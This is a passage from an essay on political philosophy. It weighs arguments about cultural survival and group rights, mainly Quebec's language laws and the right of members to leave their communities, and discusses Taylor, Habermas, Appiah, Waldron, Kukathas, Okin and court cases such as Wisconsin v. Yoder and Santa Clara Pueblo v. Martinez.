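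Réaume concludes, in Goemans's summary, that an individual's interest in such a good cannot be weighty enough to ground a right to the core of it. Morauta reconstructs two arguments for this kind of conclusion. One is that the right would oblige other people to take part, which is too much to ask. The other is that taking part has its special value only when people do it willingly (a court-ordered visit from a friend would not be friendship), and nobody can have a duty to do something willingly.

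Morauta rejects the conclusion as a general rule. How much a right may require of others depends on the case, and the interests of third parties can help justify the right. A parent's right to state support for a severely disabled child, for example, rests partly on the child's interests. But he agrees that one person's interest in speaking her native language is probably too weak to oblige others to speak it with her.

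The argument about willingness creates a problem for survivance. A law can put a girl in a French classroom, but it can't make her want to joke in French with her friends, and the joking is part of what makes the language worth having. Morauta's point that people can willingly do what they have a duty to do is a partial answer. A girl who learned French because the law required it may come to love it, and without the lessons she could not have taken part even if she wanted to. Compulsory schooling is then a preparation for the good, and its defenders have to show that it works as one.

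Réaume's idea explains why a speaker loses something real when her neighbours change languages, and why money would not replace it. But an activity ends when nobody wants to take part, so the idea gives no reason to recruit participants for the activity's own sake. Her work on Canadian law has a similar emphasis. In *Education and Linguistic Security in the Charter*, Réaume and Green (1989) argue that the Charter's minority-language schooling rights, which apply only where numbers warrant, serve linguistic security, or how safely speakers can live in their language. Réaume also warns that although these rights are meant to sustain French- and English-speaking communities, their form is partly individual, and courts accustomed to protecting individuals may undermine that purpose.

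### Peoples as well as persons

Some defenders of group rights think a culture's value need not come from its members' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Miodrag Jovanović's "value-collectivism", the view that a group can have value apart from what it contributes to its members' well-being. The encyclopedia also distinguishes group rights from the group-differentiated rights that Kymlicka defends. A group right, such as a people's right to govern itself, belongs to the group as a whole, while a group-differentiated right may belong to individuals, as when each member of an Indigenous minority has the right to fish in certain waters.

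In *Collective Rights in Multination States*, the Montreal philosopher Michel Seymour (2003) defends group rights in the strict sense. He rejects what he calls ethical individualism, the view that personal identity is prior to moral identity, that individuals are the ultimate source of moral worth, and that autonomy is the most fundamental liberal value. He holds that peoples are also sources of valid moral claims, and that neither a people's claims nor an individual's automatically override the other's.

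Seymour argues from gaps in Kymlicka's theory. If people need a societal culture in order to choose their lives, a single culture for the whole world would meet that need, so the premise doesn't justify protecting any particular one. Adding that people want to keep their own culture isn't enough, because many care more about other attachments, such as their religion. That desire also doesn't explain why immigrants should adapt to the host society and not the other way round, since both would like to keep their language. Kymlicka answers that immigrants gave up some of their claims when they chose to leave home. Seymour replies that most of them agreed to integrate, not to give up their language and history. He thinks newcomers have to integrate because the host people has a right, as a people, to survive and flourish.

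On this view, Quebec need not present its laws as protection against outsiders. Any people, majority or minority, may require a common public language, shared public institutions and a common history that citizens may interpret differently. Seymour compares these requirements to the limits that privacy places on the public's right to information. A people may not impose a religion or a way of life, and it must protect the minorities within it.

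Seymour gives peoples this standing because, he says, they maintain cultural diversity, which serves the survival of the human species. He gives value in itself to the species, but not to cultures or their diversity. He asserts the link between diversity and human survival without demonstrating it, and he wavers about its strength, calling diversity "instrumentally indispensable" and then denying that he takes it to be essential. Even if the link is real, the species might survive with half the cultures it has. On this argument, the parents in *Gosselin* would also seem to owe their children's French schooling to humanity rather than to the Quebec people, which is an odd basis for a right of that people.

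A right also needs a holder. *Group rights and shared interests* questions whether groups have the kind of agency needed to hold moral rights, though a people with a legislature can at least make decisions. Other theorists ask only whether a group has interests of its own. For Dwight Newman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, those interests are whatever makes the group's life go better as a group. Counting them is risky when members want to leave, because almost any group does better as a group if its members stay. If the group's interests count separately, a departure can harm the group even when no remaining member is worse off.

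### To whom a community owes its future

Survivance goes beyond all these interests because it aims at people who do not yet want French and may not yet exist. A government that says it owes them French will also largely determine, through its schooling, whether they come to want it.

Taylor could reply that every state forms its future citizens, as Ontario's schools do when they produce English speakers without asking the children. On his account of identity, nobody could ask them first, because we become people with views of our own only by acquiring languages, in the broad sense that includes gesture and art, from others who matter to us. He is right that someone must form children before they can consent. But this justifies raising a child in English as much as in French, so it gives no reason to overrule parents who prefer English for a child who would flourish in either language.

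Taylor's main theme, recognition, does not justify legislating for cultural survival either. He argues that people suffer real harm when the society around them reflects a demeaning picture of them. But only someone who already has the demeaned identity can be harmed in this way. A child who grows up anglophone has no francophone identity to insult, though her French-speaking grandmother may be insulted if officials treat her language as something to outgrow.

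Taylor also suggests we should presume that any culture which has animated a whole society for a long time has something important to offer all human beings. If so, the disappearance of French Quebec would be a loss to everyone. But he treats this as a starting hypothesis that people must test by studying the culture. He separates it from the demand for survival, which is only that cultures be free to defend themselves within reasonable bounds.

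The living have a better claim. A woman who has spent her life writing plays in French has an interest now in their having an audience after her death, and a legislature can give that interest some weight, much as the law gives weight to wills. But her interest is in how other people's children will live. The parents in *Gosselin* might share her wish and still think English matters more for their own child, and they seem better placed to decide what that child needs.

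Taylor seems to have changed his argument. Chénier reports that in a 1999 article for the newspaper *Le Devoir*, Taylor defended French as the common public language of a democracy, arguing that people who decide together must also deliberate together. He described Quebec's political identity as combining a commitment to human rights, equality and democracy with French as the public language and a certain relation to its history. Quebecers could revise all of this, and newcomers would have a say. Chénier reads Taylor as giving up survivance here and answering critics such as Dominique Leydet, who had argued that only the needs of present members can justify protecting a culture. Habermas and Appiah have their own objections to a right of survival.

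The new argument does not require the state to create future members of the community, because living people need a common language now. It gives good support to French schooling for immigrants' children, but less to the rule against the *Gosselin* children, who would probably have learned enough French at home to take part in public life. It favours French only as long as most Quebecers speak it, and would favour English if they gradually moved to that language. Chénier worries that Taylor may now be treating French as a mere political instrument, and thinks a philosopher so concerned about the ill effects of instrumental reason should clarify his position.

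## Habermas, Appiah and Waldron: no culture has a right to outlive its members' choices

Some philosophers who shared many of Taylor's sympathies opposed his case for legislating a culture's survival. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher best known for his theory of democratic discussion, and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana and taught in the United States, replied to him in the collection *Multiculturalism* (1994). The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had criticised Kymlicka on related grounds a few years earlier. All three agree that people need culture of some kind but deny, for different reasons, that any particular culture has a right to continue when the people who might carry it on would rather not.

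### Cultures and species

Habermas thinks a government makes a mistake when it treats a culture the way conservationists treat an endangered species, an approach he calls "preservation of species by administrative means". Conservationists can fence off a forest and breed pandas in captivity without the pandas' agreement.

Habermas starts from modern law, which gives rights to individuals and can regulate how people behave but not what they believe. It is legitimate only if the people who must obey it can also see themselves as its authors. But people become who they are within a language and a way of life that no one owns privately, so the law can't fully protect a person without protecting those too. Habermas therefore accepts much of what minorities ask for, including subsidies and powers of self-administration. He thinks each member has a claim to these things as an individual, whether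 or not outsiders admire the culture, so he doesn't need Taylor's presumption that long-lived cultures have something to offer everyone.

Habermas then argues that a tradition lasts by convincing the people it has shaped that it is worth taking up and continuing. The state can make this possible but cannot guarantee it, because a guarantee would take away the freedom to say yes or no that people need to make the tradition their own. He thinks this holds wherever people know that others live differently, and he applies it even to the Amish, a Christian group in Pennsylvania that keeps largely apart from modern life.

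Habermas has some historical support. Early modern Europe had many distinct ways of life attached to particular trades, and modernisation destroyed most of them. Nineteenth-century urban culture kept some of its features only by changing. He thinks that even a majority culture whose members feel it is safe stays alive by revising itself, sometimes to the point of breaking with its own traditions.

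The weak point in Habermas's argument is the word "guarantee". Quebec's language laws make it more likely that people will speak French in 2100, but they don't guarantee it, and Taylor never asked for that. A woman who went to French schools because the law required it can still move to Toronto at eighteen, so she has kept her freedom to say no. Habermas's argument is therefore strongest against measures that punish refusal, such as censoring critics or taking a convert's house. Against a rule about schools, he has to object that the law shaped her attachments before she could judge them, which every school does.

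People also need preparation before they can accept a cultural heritage. A girl in Brittany whose parents spoke only French to her hasn't rejected Breton, because nobody gave her the chance to accept it. Habermas says every citizen should have the opportunity to grow up in the world of a cultural heritage, and then to continue it, change it or turn away from it. He could answer the objection by asking the state to make Breton available to her, perhaps even as a compulsory subject, since a few hours a week would give her an option without taking another away.

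But the same reasoning applies to French-speaking parents in Quebec who want their child to learn English. A child without English can't choose an English-speaking life either, so the argument supports teaching both languages, not closing the English schools. Quebec's French schools teach English as a subject, so the province could reply that it leaves both options open, though the English-speaking one is less open than the parents would like.

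Habermas also needs to explain what it means for a culture to fail. Like Patten, he wants fair conditions, not a guaranteed result. But Patten points out in *Cultural Success* that even a right to fair conditions depends on some idea of success, since otherwise nobody could complain that their culture's prospects were poor. If Habermas measures fair conditions by whether people could have continued the culture, he must distinguish people who declined a real chance to do so from people who never had one, and he cannot do this by counting the remaining speakers.

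### People who do not exist yet

Appiah agrees with Taylor that a liberal state may pursue some collective goals and need not apply every rule uniformly, but he objects to the goal of cultural survival. He imagines Canada paying a group of unrelated people to speak Quebec French and follow Quebec customs on an island in the South Pacific. The language and customs would continue, but this would not satisfy the Quebecers who want survival, because they want their own descendants to carry on the culture, generation after generation, without end. Most of those descendants have not been born, and Appiah doubts that a state can promote this wish while respecting their autonomy.

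Appiah draws an analogy with arranged marriage. Some parents of Indian origin in Britain want their daughters to accept arranged marriages that the daughters resist, and liberals side with the daughters. He argues that if parents may not impose a practice on one unwilling child, a whole generation may not impose a way of life on the next, and still less on later ones.

Appiah acknowledges that children have no ready-made self for adults to leave alone. Adults have to help them form one, and can only do so according to values the adults already hold. He has no objection if a culture survives because its members have made it something their descendants want to keep. He also thinks the state should take part in education, partly to protect children's growing autonomy from their parents, churches and communities.

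This makes the comparison with marriage much weaker. A woman of twenty who refuses a husband has her own plans, which her parents are overriding. A girl of six has no settled view about the language of her schooling, so neither a French nor an English school overrides any plan of hers. If adults may raise her by their own values, French-speaking voters can ask why those values should not include their love of French.

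Appiah could reply by asking for whose sake the adults are acting. A Montreal school can teach a girl French because she will need it to work, vote and talk to her neighbours. If the law also keeps her out of an English school so that there will be enough francophones in 2080, the adults are using her for other people's purposes. One test is to imagine explaining the rule to her once she has grown up. It's easy to say what the French lessons did for her, but much harder to say what she gained from being kept out of the English school. A defender of the law might say that she gained a city that still works in French, but that came from the rule as a whole, and keeping out one more child added almost nothing to it.

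Looking at a law's purpose is messy because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. But it explains how Appiah can accept schools shaping children a great deal and still object to cultural survival as a goal.

### Scripts

Appiah also worries about identities that come with too many instructions, which he calls scripts. A script is a story about how a certain kind of person lives, and people use it to plan and make sense of their own lives. Being black or gay in the United States comes with a script, unlike being witty, and for a long time those scripts were humiliating. Appiah, who counts as both there, understands why the Black Power and gay liberation movements wrote proud scripts to replace them, and he would choose the new scripts over the old. But he would rather not have to choose, because a proud script also tells people how they ought to behave.

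Appiah sees the same problem in Quebec. He thinks that requiring people who are "ethnically" francophone to have their children taught in French "steps over a boundary", and he would say the same of anyone who told him to organise his life around his race.

The comparison seems overdrawn. A girl who learns mathematics in French can still become a nun, a punk or a federalist, and nobody at school has to tell her what a proper Quebecer is like. Appiah also describes the law slightly inaccurately, since it closes English schools to immigrants' children too, most of whom have no French Canadian ancestors. His point about inheritance is stronger. Two girls on the same street may have different schools open to them because their mothers went to different schools, which is close to what he dislikes about identities assigned by other people.

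Appiah returned to these questions in *The Trouble with Culture* (2005), a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Identity*. According to the summary of the book in Marginal Revolution's *Do people have cultural rights?* (2005), he would rather reform cultural identities, by encouraging tolerance and an interest in several languages, than respect existing ones as a matter of right. He thinks talk about culture in liberal debate is not far from the talk about race it was meant to replace. The New York Review of Books describes his position as a "rooted cosmopolitanism", which leaves room for attachment to a town or a nation.

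In an interview that Marginal Revolution quotes, he observes that farming as a way of life is dying in the United States, though nobody is shooting or abusing the children of farmers. He seems to mean that a way of life can end without anyone wronging the people who lived it. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that no wrong occurred in a given case, since economic pressure can also be unjust.

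### One culture or many fragments

Waldron disputes Kymlicka's claim that freedom depends on a secure culture of one's own. As Ashcroft (2014) reconstructs the argument in *Liberalism, Culture, and Contextual Meaning*, Waldron seems to grant that culture makes a person's options meaningful, but he denies that all the meanings have to come from a single culture. His example is a San Franciscan of Irish ancestry who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi, follows Ukrainian politics and practises Buddhist meditation. Her options make sense to her even though no one culture supplies them all. The course handout *Barry's criticisms of multiculturalism* quotes Waldron's conclusion that "People need culture, but they don't need cultural integrity."

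Waldron adds that we can't easily say where one culture stops and another starts, because cultures have always borrowed from each other. If everything the San Franciscan enjoys belonged to a single American culture because it is all available to her there, then anything a person has heard of would be part of her culture, and everyone would have a culture of their own. Ashcroft thinks that if Waldron is right, a right to culture may come to resemble freedom of religion, which protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to positive support.

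Kymlicka replies in *Multicultural Citizenship* that the San Franciscan is enjoying the variety inside one societal culture, the English-speaking society of the United States, rather than moving between several. The reply is most convincing about language. She probably reads about Ukraine in English and took up meditation at a class taught in English. She can collect fragments from everywhere because she is fluent in a language that has newspapers, bookshops and evening classes. Someone whose only language has none of these would have to learn another before living as Waldron describes.

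Waldron can accept this argument, because it shows that people need a language with a wide reach, but not that it has to be their grandparents' language. The Breton girl who grows up speaking French can hear Verdi too, so the argument gives her no grounds for complaint. An old man who speaks only Breton could still complain if he could reach the wider world only through French.

The difficulty of telling cultures apart matters less for languages. It would be hard to list what belongs to the culture of Quebec, but a teacher can quickly find out whether a child follows a lesson in French. Waldron has good reason to distrust a law that protects "our culture", because somebody would have to decide what that includes. A law about the language of schools raises this problem less, so its opponents need a different objection.

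A cosmopolitan also has some interest in other people's cultures surviving. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* cites Waldron to support the idea that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. Metcalfe (2000), in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, defends a similar cosmopolitan view, on which a culture matters for the options it contributes. If so, the San Franciscan depends on Ukrainians and Italians who keep up ways of life that she only samples. But her interest in variety can't oblige a Ukrainian family to keep up theirs. Mixing cultures also creates new options, as it did with jazz, so she won't necessarily run short of variety.

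Waldron also raises a political worry in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, where he warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged" and that loyalty to one may consist as much in hating the neighbours as in keeping up old traditions. His later chapter *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* borrows Karl Popper's argument that a people that knows how others live cannot go back to customs that nobody questions. On this view, the nostalgic attempt to go back is futile and inauthentic. This seems right about a council that punishes heresy in the name of its ancestors, but it doesn't fit a couple in Dublin who learn Irish as adults so that they can speak it to their baby. They know the alternative, since they grew up with it, and have chosen something else.

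### Assimilation that nobody forces

The political theorist Brian Barry agrees with much of this in *Culture and Equality* (2001), but is blunter. According to *Barry's criticisms of multiculturalism*, he holds that only individuals have rights, that they should have the same rights whatever group they belong to, and that the state should not actively help groups maintain their cultures. He also complains that arguments about recognising cultures have drawn attention away from extreme economic inequality, which he thinks is much more serious.

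Barry also defends assimilation. He says a group's loss of its separate identity is bad only under certain conditions, such as when somebody forces it, whereas multiculturalists treat it as bad in itself. The loss can also happen without anyone trying to bring it about. Barry points out that people don't assimilate just by giving up their old ways, because the other group must also accept them as members. If it refuses, they have only adopted its culture, which he calls mere acculturation.

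This adds to Waldron's picture by showing who may have wronged people who leave a culture. If a family drops its language to gain acceptance and still meets contempt in the new one, the majority owes the family that acceptance, even if the old language disappears entirely. Barry thinks people can belong to a nation without giving anything up, because they can add a national identity to the one they already have.

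He is less persuasive about state support, since a government that has to work in some language is already supporting one.

### When the state stands aside

Kymlicka built much of his theory on this point about language. It is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks the state should secure fair conditions and then leave the outcome to its citizens, because a state that declines to legislate also favours some culture, usually the majority's. If Canada had no language laws, its French-speaking children would still grow up surrounded by English films and English-speaking employers.

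Habermas concedes that every legal system expresses a particular way of life, and that the choice of an official language or a school curriculum affects how a nation understands itself. He adds that such choices depend on who happens to live within the borders. If French Canadians had their own state, they would form different majorities and pass different laws, which he regards as a good reason to consider federal arrangements. However, he holds that a province, like the country, may write a shared idea of the good into its laws but may not privilege one way of life at the expense of others inside its territory.

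Habermas separates the political culture that all citizens share from the customs of the groups they belong to. A state can ask immigrants to accept its constitution as its citizens interpret it and to join in public debate as people do there, but it can't require them to adopt the majority's habits. He contrasts the United States, which he thinks has largely followed this rule, with Bismarck's Prussia, which tried to turn Poles into Germans. A country that follows the rule has to accept that its identity will change as newcomers join the debate. On this view, Quebec could teach immigrants' children French so that they can take part in politics, but it would have no grounds for complaint if those children later voted for a different language policy.

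Language doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division, because a state needs a common language for public debate and people also use that language to sing to their children. Blanchard (2004), in *Community, Politics and Language*, argues that Habermas should therefore recognise linguistic communities. Blanchard compares a language to an institution with a limited set of rules and definitions, which its speakers settle together in grammars and dictionaries. A person can learn these rules without adopting the speakers' whole outlook. Since no speaker can make up the rules alone, Blanchard concludes that a democracy based on discussion must respect the authority of the community that maintains them.

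Habermas could accept the comparison and most of the conclusion. Because a community has authority over how its language works, no individual can decide what a French word means. But that authority doesn't give the community a say over whether someone goes on speaking French, just as a chess federation can set the rules of chess but can't forbid people to take up bridge.

Appiah and Waldron can also grant that standing aside isn't neutral. Appiah already accepts this, since he says that state schools inevitably pass on values. Waldron would have to reply that a state should choose its public languages by what living people need to understand one another and reach a wide range of options, which in a bilingual city could well mean two languages. The objection gives a minority a good claim to the kind of help that the majority receives without asking. It doesn't show that either government may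 close a school to its own members to keep up the number of speakers, because both could be wrong to do that.

### A loss that is hard to undo

A custom is usually easier to recover than a language. If people in Quebec stop going to Mass, grandchildren who miss it can start going again. Grandchildren whose family stopped speaking its language need years of study to learn it, and they may have nobody to practise with. Once the last fluent speakers die, learners have only books and recordings. Hebrew returned to everyday speech, but Jews had never stopped using it for prayer and scholarship, and few small languages have a comparable literature.

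Appiah's concern for people not yet born therefore counts both for and against protecting a language by law. A law that compels children to carry on a language limits their choices, but so does a generation that lets the language disappear before they can choose it. He can't dismiss the second limit by saying that future people have no wishes yet, because his argument relies on the autonomy they will have.

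He could fairly say that nobody can keep every option open. Parents who raise their children in Welsh on a farm close some options, and parents who move to London close others. We don't usually think that either couple has violated their children's autonomy. But we can reasonably ask the present generation not to destroy an option that it could keep open with a modest sacrifice. This supports recording the old speakers, training teachers and offering the language in schools, so that a later generation has something to begin from. It doesn't support making today's children live in the language, because that places a large burden on them for the sake of a choice that others may never want to make.

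Defenders of cultural survival don't think archiving a language is enough, because an archived language isn't the one they love. Habermas would answer that a language can stay in use only if people find it worth using. We would need evidence from particular places to know how far schools can help produce such people.

### What a government may still do

These critics still allow governments to do a good deal, though they differ over how much. Habermas allows the most. Besides subsidies and self-administration, he says that Indigenous peoples can claim support for special moral reasons, because the majority took over their country. Barry allows the least, since he doesn't want the state to support groups as such. Governments also have a reason to spend that doesn't depend on group rights, because the market may supply too few cultural goods. A publisher may never earn back the cost of a Breton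 dictionary, even if many people would be glad that it exists, but a state can pay for one as it pays for a museum.

Poverty gives another reason. In a passage that Goldbard (2006), in *cultural complexity*, quotes from Appiah, he says that we can't force a community's children to stay for the sake of an authentic culture, or subsidise thousands of separate communities indefinitely when they no longer make economic sense. But he treats it as a genuine problem when people can't afford to continue something they care about, because they are "too poor to live the life they want to lead". Goldbard, a critic of Appiah, thinks he dismisses cultural protection too easily, and describes him as telling people whose markets have filled with Western goods that it is just too bad. The complaint has some force, because Appiah's distinction is hard to use if falling prices are the reason a way of life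 no longer makes economic sense. Still, it changes what a government should offer. A weaver who gives up her craft because she can't live on it has a claim to a better income, and she keeps that claim if she then decides to spend the money on training as a nurse. (Whether people who give up a language are in her position, and would keep it if others did, is a separate question.)

Voluntary revival is consistent with the arguments of Habermas and Appiah, and Waldron's doubts about nostalgia are not a reason to forbid it. Parents can start a nursery in the old language, and the state can pay for it on the same terms as other nurseries. If the nursery is half empty after ten years of fair funding, the organisers can try to improve it or persuade more families to come, but they may not ask the government to close another nursery nearby.

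Adults can also found a village where everyone agrees to speak the old language, much as monks agree to keep silence. Habermas would protect this as free association, as long as the law lets anyone leave. Appiah would probably also want someone from outside to check what the village teaches its children, because they never agreed to its rules.

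## Kukathas and his critics: groups may bind members who are free to leave

Chandran Kukathas would treat every cultural group much as Habermas treats that village. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), and at greater length in his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a group may bind members who are free to leave, even to illiberal rules, but has no claim to the state's help in keeping its culture going. Norton (2021) notes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that recent liberals usually hold the reverse, that a group may claim the state's help but may not impose illiberal rules on its members. Kymlicka's theory is the leading example of that view.

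### Islands in a liberal sea

Like Kymlicka, Kukathas starts from individuals, but from their freedom to associate rather than their need for a culture. He thinks people may live together under whatever rules they accept, and that outsiders have no authority to rewrite those rules. He opposes special rights for groups partly because groups keep changing, often in response to the law. A state that gives a group powers tends to fix it in its current form, and usually strengthens the people already in charge.

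Most members were born into their group and never chose it. Kukathas doesn't think this matters much, because he values liberty of conscience more than autonomy. In his view, a woman who has followed her mother's religion all her life, without ever asking whether she should, is free as long as nobody forces her to act against her conscience. Kymlicka would say she lacks something important if she never had the means to question her religion.

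Norton explains that the archipelago of the title is a liberal society pictured as a sea of small islands. Each island is an association that sets and enforces its own rules. The society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, even though many of the islands are not liberal. Most liberals agree that freedom of association and exit are necessary for a liberal society, but Norton observes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are also sufficient.

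This leaves the state with little to do, though the Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas does not rule out a role for it. In the 1992 essay he says that groups must still respect prohibitions on slavery, physical coercion and cruel or degrading treatment. By 1997, in "Cultural Toleration", he accepts that his theory could shelter communities that leave children unschooled or refuse them ordinary medical care.

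Kukathas accepts this because he fears that a state strong enough to correct every island would also be strong enough to impose its own mistakes on all of them. Canada's residential schools support his concern. For about a century, officials took Indigenous children from their parents for what they said was the children's own good, and many children suffered abuse or died. The example doesn't show that every intervention is wrong, but Kukathas is right that the people who intervene need watching too.

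### What a leaver may take

Much depends on what it means to be free to leave. In the 1960s, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled some members who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. They asked the courts for a share of the colony's property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court refused, because the members had signed articles under which everything belonged to the colony and a person who left or was expelled took nothing. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away.

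The members had no other savings. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal held that Hutterites owed income tax only on the subsistence they received, not on a share of the colony's profits. A man who had worked on a colony from age fifteen to fifty would therefore leave with no house, no pension and perhaps no experience of paying rent.

Kukathas argues that what a person would lose by leaving makes the choice harder but no less free. An executive who would lose a fortune by resigning can still resign. Kymlicka replied in 1992 that a person needs more than permission to go, including some education and some knowledge of the outside world. Kymlicka seems closer to the truth about the Hutterites. An executive who resigns gives up future pay but keeps what she has already earned, while a Hutterite who leaves loses his home and the proceeds of his past work at once.

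But giving everyone who leaves a full share would harm the members who stay. Suppose a colony of 100 people owns land and machinery worth $10 million. If ten people leave with equal shares, the other ninety have to raise $1 million, probably by selling land or borrowing against it. A few such departures could end the colony, and the people who stayed had also relied on the rule. A smaller payment, enough for a year's rent and some training, would make leaving possible without threatening the common property. Where the state already gives everyone health care and a basic income, leaving is easier, and the state doesn't need to interfere with the colony.

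Leaving and expulsion can also be hard to tell apart. According to the judgment in a later Hutterite case, *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of Canada*, Hutterites punish a wrongdoer by shunning him, and regard someone who refuses the punishment as having removed himself from the church. The Supreme Court overturned Daniel Hofer's expulsion because the colony had not given him proper notice or a fair chance to answer. The judges did not have to decide whether shunning is a good custom, which suggests that courts can protect members' procedural rights without interfering with a group's beliefs.

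### Who is able to leave

A child's ability to leave her community later depends on what she learns now. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, and a court fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. The majority accepted expert evidence that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community, and thought an extra year or two of school would do little for children who were already learning farm and household work. They also thought Amish people who left would find jobs, because employers value reliability and hard work.

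Justice Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children's own wishes mattered, and only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified about hers. He said a child might want to be a pianist or an oceanographer. The majority had asked whether a young person who left would become a burden on others, a much lower standard than whether she could live the life she wanted.

The Amish do more than many groups to give members a real chance to leave. They baptise adults, not infants, and they shun people who break their baptismal vows but not those who leave before baptism. A nineteen-year-old can therefore decide whether to stay before she is bound. But she decides with only eight years of schooling, because her parents and their church chose to end it when she was fourteen.

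Kymlicka objects when religious groups keep children out of public schools so that they won't be tempted to leave the group. The legal scholar Janet Halley replies in *Culture Constrains* that all cultural preservation policies aimed at children try to keep them from being tempted to leave. She is right, and Quebec's school law does this too, but the policies differ in degree. A girl who finishes a French high school in Montreal can train as an engineer almost anywhere, while one who leaves school at fourteen has to make up years of education first.

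Halley was replying to the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, whose essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) is the best-known feminist criticism of cultural rights. Okin argues that many cultures are largely concerned with controlling women, and that this control operates mostly at home, through marriage, housework and the raising of daughters. A test like Kymlicka's, which covers civil and political liberties, can easily miss it, because a minority may let women vote while their families decide whom they marry. She adds that older men usually negotiate for a group, and wants younger women to take part.

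Okin's criticism applies even more strongly to Kukathas, since he doesn't ask groups to respect those liberties. In a 2002 article on exit, she argues that girls in traditional groups often get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and grow up expecting to be wives and mothers. A woman of twenty-two with three children may have to choose between staying and losing them. So the members with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to.

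This also affects women who stay. If a son can get a job in the city, his father has a reason to listen when he complains about the family's rules, while a daughter who can't leave has much less bargaining power. Members who are less able to leave therefore also have less influence over how the culture changes.

Okin went further and suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed to support women's equality. Several critics replied that she underestimated what women value in these communities and how often women themselves reform them. That is a fair criticism of her general picture of minority cultures, but it doesn't answer her point about exit, because a woman who values her community and wants to reform it is also better off if she can realistically leave.

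The legal philosopher Leslie Green reaches a similar conclusion about "internal minorities", his term for minorities within a minority group, such as a gay man in a conservative religious community or the English speakers of Quebec. In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), Green argues that the reasons for protecting a minority from the majority also apply inside the minority. If the Amish need protection because they are few and others have power over their lives, a dissenter among the Amish needs it for the same reason. He warns that a society that forgets this may become a "mosaic of tyrannies".

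Green also doubts that members consent just because they are free to leave. Leaving a religion or a culture is risky and painful, so people may stay unwillingly. Kukathas could reply that dissenters may found a community of their own. This works for a hundred families who disagree with their bishop, but hardly for a sixteen-year-old boy who knows nobody else like him.

Kukathas might still say that none of this matters to his theory, because he promised to protect conscience, not autonomy or an equal chance of leaving. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share that aim but think he fails to achieve it. The freedom to leave protects the conscience of a person who has stopped believing, but it does much less for a believer who disagrees. For example, a woman might believe everything her church teaches except that she must obey her husband. If she leaves, she gives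 up worship that her conscience requires, and if she stays, she must do something that her conscience rejects.

### Members who want to stay

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and had married a Navajo man. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, but they could not vote in the Pueblo's elections or inherit her house, and they had no right to stay after her death.

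A 1968 federal law required tribes to give everyone in their jurisdiction equal protection of the laws, so Martinez sued. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised federal courts to hear such a suit, because Congress also wanted to protect tribal self-government. The ruling left her to seek a remedy from the Pueblo, whose council had made the rule.

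Being free to leave did not help Martinez, because she was suing so that her children, who would eventually have had to move, could stay. Kukathas would probably say that an association may decide who belongs to it. That is easier to accept about a chess club than about the Pueblo, where the children had lived all their lives and had done nothing to lose their place.

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, lost her Indian status under Canada's Indian Act when she married a man without it. Men who married women without status kept their own and passed it to their wives. When her marriage ended, Lovelace had no legal right to live on the reserve. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture and use her language with other members of her group, since no such community existed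 outside Tobique. Parliament changed the law in 1985.

Kukathas has an easy answer in this case, because the Canadian state wrote the rule and on his view it had no business defining who was Maliseet. But his answer would be different if the community had made the same rule itself. Some communities did want to keep the women out. The Sawridge band in Alberta, for instance, went to court to resist admitting women whose status the 1985 amendment had restored. Lovelace's case also shows that it matters whether a person can come back, because marrying out or trying life in the city is much riskier for a young woman if her group won't let her return.

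The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects that the right of exit makes women like Martinez choose between their rights and their culture. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) she proposes dividing authority over the same people between the group and the state. Under this scheme, a religious community could control who is married and which children belong to the group, while the state controlled how property is divided when a marriage ends, or the other way round. A member could turn to the other authority at fixed points if the first one failed her. Shachar expects that both would then treat members better to keep their loyalty.

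On this approach, the Pueblo might decide who takes part in its ceremonies and how it traces descent, while another body decided whether the Martinez children could keep their mother's house. This would address Levy's complaint that one body holds religious, political and economic power. But these questions are closely connected in a small community with limited land. The Pueblo adopted its rule partly because mixed marriages were increasing the number of people with a claim on its resources. If a federal judge decides who gets houses, she also decides to some extent who lives in the Pueblo, and the Pueblo has good historical reasons to distrust her. An appeal court run jointly by several tribes might be more acceptable, though it would need judges from outside the Pueblo whom both sides trusted.

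### A councillor in Whitehorse

A similar conflict recently reached the courts in Canada. The Vuntut Gwitchin, a self-governing Indigenous people in the Yukon, require their chief and councillors to live in the village of Old Crow or move there within fourteen days of election. Cindy Dickson wanted to stand for the council, but she lived 800 kilometres away in Whitehorse, where her son could get medical care that Old Crow lacked. She argued that the rule violated her right to equality under the Canadian Charter.

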